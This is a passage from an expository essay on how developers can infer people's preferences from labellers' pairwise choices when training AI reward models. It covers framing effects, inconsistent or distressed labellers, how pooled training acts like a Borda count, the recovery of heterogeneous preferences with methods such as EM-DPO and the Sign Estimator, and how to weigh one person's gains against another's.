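The exclusion restriction is that the position of the error affects whether labellers notice it but not how bad it is. This is fairly plausible for a dose, although a mistake at the end might do less harm if users also stop reading early. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone notices the error at the top. If 20 percent miss it even there, the 90 percent figure implies that everyone who notices it rejects the answer, and the Bradley-Terry gap has no upper limit. Eye-tracking data could help the developer check who read the relevant line.

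### Display order and consistent choosers

Labellers may read everything and still choose differently when an irrelevant feature of the task changes. Economists call such a feature a *frame*. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule that counts one option as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If her choice between two options changes with the frame, the rule doesn't rank them.

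*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) shows what can be learned about the preferences of people who choose consistently, and what more we need to know about everyone else. Suppose a developer randomizes the order of two answers, A and B, and A wins 70 percent of the time when shown first and 50 percent when shown second. If nobody chooses an answer because it is shown second, the 50 percent who choose A when it is second would also choose it when it is first. The 30 percent who choose B when A is first would always choose B. The other 20 percent choose whichever answer comes first. Of the people who choose consistently, 62.5 percent (50/80) prefer A.

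The 20 percent who follow position could all prefer A or all prefer B, so the share of the whole population that prefers A lies between 50 and 70 percent. Developers who randomize the order and pool the results would report 60 percent, which is correct only if exactly half of those who follow position prefer A.

The assumption that no labeller favours the second answer also matters. If some do, the same data are compatible with 30 percent of labellers always choosing A, 10 percent always choosing B, 40 percent choosing the first answer and 20 percent choosing the second. In that case, 75 percent of consistent choosers prefer A. Without the assumption, this share could be anywhere from 62.5 to 100 percent, so we would still know that most consistent choosers prefer A, but much less about the whole population.

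To narrow the range for the whole population, Goldin and Reck study how preferences are related to sensitivity to the frame, using data on automatic enrolment in pension plans. A developer could do something similar by comparing groups of labellers. Suppose half of the labellers work slowly and half work fast. Among the slow labellers, A wins 72 percent of comparisons when shown first and 68 percent when shown second. Among the fast ones, the figures are 68 and 32 percent. The combined figures are again 70 and 50 percent. Of the labellers who choose consistently, 71 percent of the slow ones and 50 percent of the fast ones prefer A. If the inconsistent labellers in each group have the same tastes as the consistent ones, 60.4 percent of the whole population prefers A. This estimate is lower than 62.5 percent because more of the fast labellers follow position, so they are underrepresented among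 the consistent labellers.

### What counts as a frame

Treating display order as a frame is an exclusion restriction that almost everyone would accept, because no user would benefit from having her answer listed first in a comparison she never sees.

It is harder to decide whether a confident tone is a frame. Confidence is useful information if the system sounds confident only when it is likely to be right, but misleading if it always sounds equally confident. The developer would need to check the system's accuracy before deciding, and she can't do that from the labellers' choices.

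Whether flattery counts as a frame is also contested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. Suppose a compliment raises an answer's share from 50 to 70 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for display order, so a developer could again calculate that 62.5 percent of consistent choosers prefer the answer. But some people may value encouragement, such as when they are learning to draw, and treating every compliment as a frame would remove that value from the reward. If no compliments were treated as frames, the reward would favor telling people what they want to hear even when they have asked for an honest opinion.

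Instructions can change the question labellers are answering. Labellers aren't being inconsistent if they choose differently when asked for the more helpful answer than when asked for the safer one. Two labellers may also interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each might give the same answer every time, so a consistency test would not reveal the difference.

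### Labels without a preference behind them

Some labels may not reflect any preference. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Other people have relevant concerns but form a preference only when asked, so the wording of the question influences which concerns come to mind. In experiments, people sometimes choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

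Different mixes of firm preference, weak preference and random choice can produce the same share of labellers choosing an answer. If 75 percent choose A, it may be that 75 percent always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Every labeller may instead have a weak preference for A and choose it with probability 75 percent. Or half may firmly prefer A while the other half have no preference and pick at random. If the developer asks everyone again later, each labeller's two answers will match 100 percent of the time in the first case, 62.5 percent in the second and 75 percent in the third. The test works only if labellers don't remember their first answers.

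Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend rewording questions and changing the display order, because repeating a question in the same words would not show whether a preference depends on those words. They accept that many judgements probably reflect stable preferences, such as choosing between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. They are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality and controversial advice.

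In one analysis of two preference datasets, removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These effects are large, but they don't show that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value. Inconsistent labellers may have different values from consistent ones, as in the example of fast and slow labellers, and removing the inconsistent ones gives their values no weight.

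### The labeller's working conditions

A labeller's state of mind may also affect her choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful or distressing work changes what labellers prefer. Suppose rested labellers are indifferent between practical advice and warm reassurance, but distressed ones prefer reassurance by a reward gap of 1. If 60 percent of judgements come from distressed labellers, labellers choose reassurance 64 percent of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.57 in its favour. Hiring more labellers under the same conditions would not correct this. More labels would help if moods varied independently and their effects averaged to zero.

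This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but do not report results. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers. A developer could test the hypothesis by randomly assigning breaks, or by randomizing whether labellers compare answers before or after reviewing disturbing material.

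If the effect is real, the developer would still have to decide which judgements to use. Rested labellers seem the obvious choice for questions about tax law. When a user is distressed, a labeller in a similar state might know better what would help, or might simply want the same comfort as the user.

### Are error-free choices values?

A labeller's choice may not express what she values even if she knows all the relevant facts, reads every word and is not influenced by the frame. In 1977 the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, choosing what they think they ought to do even when another option would be better for them. A labeller might pick a refusal she considers silly because she has agreed to follow the company's guidelines. She has made no mistake, but her choice reflects her sense of duty and the guidelines rather than her opinion of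 the refusal. People may also stop wanting things they have never been able to get, and their choices will then understate what would improve their lives.

The usual reply is that choices can be evidence of values without being values, just as we can use a thermometer reading to infer the temperature if we know how temperature affects the instrument. This is a good reply, but it requires us to know how values affect choices, which is the problem of the planner again. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this problem to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. The comparison is a little loose, since what a person values is itself a fact about her, but deciding which of her choices are mistakes does seem to involve a judgement about how she ought to choose.

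Defenders of choice data can also point out that the alternatives have similar problems. What people say they value depends on how we ask, and letting experts decide replaces the labeller's judgement with theirs. Philosophers have proposed using the values a person would hold after careful reflection, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider these proposals underdefined and disputed.

A developer can at least show labellers a sample of their earlier choices, point out the wrong dose or the hidden error, and ask whether they stand by each choice. If they withdraw a choice once they know about the dose, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by the silly refusal, the developer can ask whether they would want that response themselves or chose it only because the guidelines required it.

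## When people want different things

Labellers who know the facts and stand by every choice can still disagree, because their tastes and values differ. A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's choices combines those preferences, usually without deciding how.

Suppose 85 percent of users prefer answer A by 0.5, 15 percent prefer answer B by 5, and all of them choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. The share of comparisons that A wins is

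0.85 × σ(0.5) + 0.15 × σ(−5) = 0.85 × 0.622 + 0.15 × 0.007 = 0.53.

A reward model trained on these choices scores A higher than B by log(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12. But the average gap is 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 5 = −0.325, which favors B.

Making a strong preference stronger has little effect here because nobody can choose B more than 100 percent of the time. People who prefer B by 5 already choose it in 99.3 percent of comparisons. If they preferred it by 50, A's share would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point.

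Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but badly hurts the few who need the money.

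Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out how much each person influences the pooled reward when rewards are weighted sums of features and the feature differences between answers are normally distributed. People whose choices are more predictable get less weight. If a typical difference between answers is worth 0.5 to one person and 5 to another, the second person cares ten times as much but has only 3.2 times as much influence. Someone who cares a hundred times as much as the first person has 3.4 times as much influence. The formula implies that influence levels off as people care more, much as it does when everyone has one vote. This is milder than the paper's claim that, in the limit, training ignores the people who care most strongly.

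### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers and all pairs are equally common, a reward model trained on pooled data ranks the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

Training adjusts the rewards until the number of wins the model predicts for each answer matches the number in the data. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so the answer with more wins must have the higher reward.

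Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. A gets 60 percent of the vote against each of the others. B gets 40 percent against A and 100 percent against C, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model ranks B first because its average is higher, although A would win a vote against either rival. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without examining them.

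There is a case for ranking B first, since it is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40 percent. But the 60 percent have a reason to lie. If they claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would be 60 percent for A, 50 for C and 40 for B, so their favourite, A, would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can have this incentive whenever developers pool their choices.

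The result also depends on how often the developer samples each answer. If C made up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, the reward model would rank A first. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) checked how often this could happen with real opinions by estimating different groups' rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking for 20 percent of the questions and the top option for 9 percent. In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 23 percent of the sampling probability was enough.

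Pooling can also favour answers that nobody likes much. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative, although their average reward is only 1, compared with 1.33 each for long and short summaries.

### Recovering the distribution of preferences

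A developer who knew how preferences were distributed could calculate the average reward or train different models for different people. Anonymous pairwise choices do not identify this distribution. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if all six possible rankings are equally common.

Asking people to pick their favourite of the three separates these cases. In the first, A and C get half of the choices each and B gets none. In the second, each answer gets a third. More generally, anyone who prefers B to C but does not pick B from all three must rank them A, B, C, so

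share with ranking A, B, C = share choosing B over C − share choosing B from all three.

This gives 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 in the first case and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 in the second. The same calculation works for the other five rankings.

With four answers, even choices from every possible menu can be insufficient, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. Suppose A is a good brief answer, B a good detailed one, C a bad brief one and D a bad detailed one. Compare two populations:

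| | Half of people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population 2 | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In both populations, people choose A or B whenever either is available, and they split evenly between A and B and between C and D. Every menu therefore produces the same choice shares in both populations. But a user who prefers A to B always prefers C to D in the first population and D to C in the second. A developer who wants to personalize answers needs to know which population the users come from, and could find out from full rankings or from two choices by the same person.

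One remedy is to rule out some rankings in advance, but Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that as the number of options grows, the fraction of possible rankings an identified model can allow rapidly approaches zero.

### Random coefficients

Economists usually restrict preferences by assuming that utility depends on a few features. In the *random-coefficients logit*, or mixed logit, each person has her own list of weights β, and her utility for an option is the weighted sum of its features plus a Gumbel term. The share choosing option i is the logit formula averaged over the population:

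P(i) = average over β of exp(β·x_i) / [exp(β·x_1) + … + exp(β·x_J)],

where x_i is the list of option i's features. The analyst wants to recover the distribution of β without assuming its shape.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) apply this model to chatbot training. They show that if each person makes only one choice between two answers, the distribution of β is not identified, because σ(v) + σ(−v) = 1. For example, if half the people have weights β and half have weights −β, every pair splits 50–50, whatever β is.

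Suppose half of users gain 2 units of utility each time an answer goes from short to medium or from medium to long, and the other half lose 2. When users compare any two lengths, they choose each one half the time, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But when users choose from all three lengths, 12 percent choose medium, compared with 33 percent if nobody cared.

For choices among three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues import a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which proves that one choice per person identifies the whole distribution if there are unlimited people and three other conditions hold:

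- The distribution of β must not have very heavy tails. Normal and uniform distributions qualify, but the lognormal, which economists often use for tastes that share a sign, does not.
- The features of every option must vary continuously around zero, so that the data include options that differ only slightly, in every direction.
- People's weights must be unrelated to the options they see, which fails if users write their own prompts.

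The condition on features is hard to meet with text. A developer can vary an answer's length almost continuously, but a particular warning is either present or absent.

In the same model, pairs can reveal the average weights, though not their distribution. For a small gap, σ(gap) is close to 1/2 + gap/4, so people with strong preferences no longer choose the same option nearly 100 percent of the time. Suppose the developer could make versions of A and B that differed only a tenth as much. The gaps would be 0.05 and −0.5, and A would win 49.2 percent of comparisons, so the vote would correctly favour B. The developer would need about 17,000 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split with reasonable confidence.

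Shirali and colleagues prove that it is impossible, in general, to learn from anonymous comparisons which answer has the higher average reward. The linear model avoids this by assuming that, for each person, a tenth of the difference between two answers is worth a tenth as much as the whole difference. This assumption may hold for length but is less plausible for a dangerous dose.

### An algorithm for hidden types

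To use these ideas in training, Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people belong to a fixed number of hidden types. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, first estimates how likely each labeller is to belong to each type. For example, if two types are equally common, and a labeller made three choices that the first type makes with probability 0.8 each and the second with probability 0.4 each, she belongs to the first type with probability 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.4³), or about 89 percent. The algorithm then trains one language model per type with DPO, weighting each labeller's choices by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

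The researchers tested it on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose once between phrases describing a personality. The table shows how often the best of the trained models for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
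| EM-DPO, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO with known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Choices among three options helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results remained far below those with known types. Some of the improvement may be because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two.

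In a second experiment, simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan but slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers then combined the models into one that minimizes the largest *regret*, the reward a group loses by not having its own model. Its largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

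Under different assumptions, choices between two options can be enough to identify how values are distributed across people. Lin (2026) proves this for choices between lotteries in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*. Suppose everyone agrees which answer is worst and which is best, and we set their utilities to 0 and 1. If 30 percent of people prefer a middle answer for certain to a lottery with a 60 percent chance of the best answer and a 40 percent chance of the worst, then 30 percent value the middle answer at more than 0.6. Varying these chances reveals the whole distribution of utilities for the middle answer. With several middle answers, suitable lotteries also reveal the joint distribution of their utilities.

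Assuming agreement about best and worst rules out groups with exactly opposite preferences. The proof also assumes that people maximize expected utility and choose without error. Lin shows that the result fails for weighted expected utility, a slightly broader class of preferences, when there are four or more prizes.

### More than one choice from the same person

The "necessity of ternary preferences" in the subtitle of the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues applies only when each person makes a single choice. In the example about length, having each person compare a second pair of answers would reveal the two groups. Seventy-nine percent of people would choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times, compared with 50 percent if nobody cared about length.

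Recovering one person's full list of weights takes much more. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the developer needs that person's choice probabilities for at least as many different pairs as there are features. Aouad and colleagues represent answers with 2,880 features, so each person would have to judge thousands of pairs, many of them repeatedly. The developer can reduce this burden by assuming, as in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), that everyone's reward is a mixture of a few shared rewards. The developer then estimates only a few numbers per person, but will miss any taste that the shared rewards leave out.

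Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct DPO. If g is the average reward gap and V is its variance across people, then

share choosing A ≈ σ(g) + ½ σ″(g) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO leaves out the last term. V can be estimated from how consistently people repeat their choices, but not from anonymous data.

In a simulation with three types of user, this correction moved the trained model closer to the best one. But it is an approximation meant for cases where people differ moderately. In the example with 85 and 15 percent, the estimated variance would be 0.78 when the true variance is 3.86, and the correction would put A ahead by 0.15 instead of 0.12.

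If people of every type judge every pair, the developer could recover the average reward gap exactly by training only on unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds of everyone choosing A versus everyone choosing B are exp(sum of their reward gaps). For 17 people who prefer A by 0.5 and 3 who prefer B by 5, the sum is −6.5, and dividing by 20 gives the correct average of −0.325. But these 20 people would all agree only about once in 16 million attempts.

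Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably finds the best model must discard every pair on which the types disagree. In their experiment with three simulated types, training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. They redrew the labels for each pair until all three types agreed, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing data when labels are discarded. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

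### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid tracking individuals by assuming that preferences are symmetric around the average, so that for each person who likes an answer more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average reward.

The Sign Estimator chooses the reward that correctly predicts the most choices, regardless of how large the predicted gaps are. It has the same objective as Manski's maximum score estimator, and its error shrinks at the same slow cube-root rate. In the example with three answers, it would rank A first, following the majority in every pair, while ordinary training ranks B first.

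To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini simulate 200 people, using summaries of their answers to a long survey. They measured the angle between the estimated and true average weights, where 0 degrees is perfect and 90 degrees means the two are unrelated. The Sign Estimator reduced the angle from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12 to 8 percent. The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into hidden types, although that method used information about which choices came from the same person.

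The result is encouraging because these people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but a language model generated their preferences. A later version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicts preferences more accurately than standard training on real human-feedback datasets. This is useful evidence about prediction, but those datasets do not contain the true average reward, so they cannot show whether the method recovers it.

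The symmetry assumption is least plausible where pooling does the most harm. In the Pell Grant example, many people slightly prefer one option and a few strongly prefer the other. The Sign Estimator ranks the majority's choice higher, as ordinary training does.

### What a 50–50 split means

A developer may also want to know whether people disagree at all. An even split, like the 75 percent majority in the earlier example, can arise in different ways. Everyone may waver, people may firmly disagree, or nobody may have a preference but the interface forces them to pick. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases. The table shows what other data would reveal.

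| | Two different people disagree | One person contradicts herself when asked again | People decline to choose if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Subtracting the second column from the first gives a measure of lasting disagreement, and the last column measures hidden ties. The developer needs both kinds of data to separate all three cases. Averaging more labels makes sense if people waver, personalization may help if the split is lasting, and ties call for a different question or no label.

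Saravanan and colleagues assume that people break ties by a fair coin toss and answer independently when asked again. In the first two columns, if labellers remembered their first answer, ties would look like lasting disagreement. If everyone without a preference picked the longer answer, ties would look like a shared preference. The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data. Even lasting disagreement may reflect different beliefs about the facts rather than different values.

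Repeated choices also reveal little about how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the example with 85 and 15 percent, they could show that a minority consistently prefers B, but would barely indicate whether by 5 or by 50.

### Comparing one person's unit with another's

The average of −0.325 depends on the assumption that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. The developer could not test this assumption even if she knew every person's choice probabilities exactly, because multiplying one person's rewards and noise by ten would leave that person's choices unchanged but make them count ten times as much in the average.

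Aouad and colleagues justify averaging by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It states that if individuals and society all maximize expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights. Minimizing the largest regret also requires a common unit, because it compares one group's loss with another's.

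Suppose a developer can make one of three improvements to a chatbot. Each would benefit one user, and the others don't care about it.

| | Maya | Tom | Inès |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of her or his improvement, in units of that person's noise | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of that person's reward gaps, in the same units | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Value divided by the standard deviation | 1 | **2** | 1 |
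| Willingness to pay | 2 euros | 1 euro | **10 euros** |

Maya's improvement wins if we assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, Tom's wins if we assume that everyone's rewards have equal variance, and Inès's wins if we assume that a euro counts the same for everyone. All three assumptions fit the users' choices equally well.

Standard training assumes *equal noise* when it sets the noise scale to 1. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. It proves that, under this assumption, response times can reveal the average preference even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. A labeller who hurries because she is paid per task would seem to have stronger preferences than she does.

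The assumption of equal noise is most plausible for labellers who do the same task with the same care. Their errors then presumably come from similar limits of attention, so a difference that they all notice equally often may matter about equally to each of them. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed, for a similar reason, treating the smallest pleasures that different people can notice as equal.

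But noise can also come from inexperience or fatigue. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) discusses models that give each annotator a separate noise scale and interpret it as competence. In such a model, an annotator who chooses erratically wants the same things as everyone else but judges them badly. If the model assumed equal noise for all annotators, the same choices would imply that she cares less.

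*Equal variance* gives everyone's preferences the same overall spread. It best suits a public service whose operator owes all users an equal say and has no reliable evidence about who cares more. It also stops people from gaining influence by expressing everything more strongly. But as with the standardized prices described earlier, someone with a great deal at stake counts no more than someone who hardly cares about anything, and the weights depend on which questions people judge. Lin's scale from 0 to 1 similarly gives the distance between worst and best the same value for everyone, which is harmless for predicting choices but not for adding up people's gains.

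*Equal euros* makes most sense for a commercial product whose users have similar incomes. If Inès gains 10 euros' worth and the others would together have gained 3, she could compensate them and still be better off. This argument is much weaker if they never receive the compensation. When incomes differ widely, the rule also gives richer people more influence, as in the earlier discussion of willingness to pay.

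Shirali and colleagues favour the average over all users, which counts each person equally, but call the choice "inherently a social and policy question". They add that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who did so would need to say who counts as disadvantaged and how much more weight to give them.

Personalization can avoid the need to compare the strength of different people's preferences when an answer affects only the person who receives it. One user can have brief recipes and another detailed ones. But if a customer wants help writing a cruel review of a small restaurant, the answer also affects the owner. The developer then has to weigh the customer's gain against the owner's loss, and neither person's choices reveal how much gain to the customer would offset a given loss to the owner.
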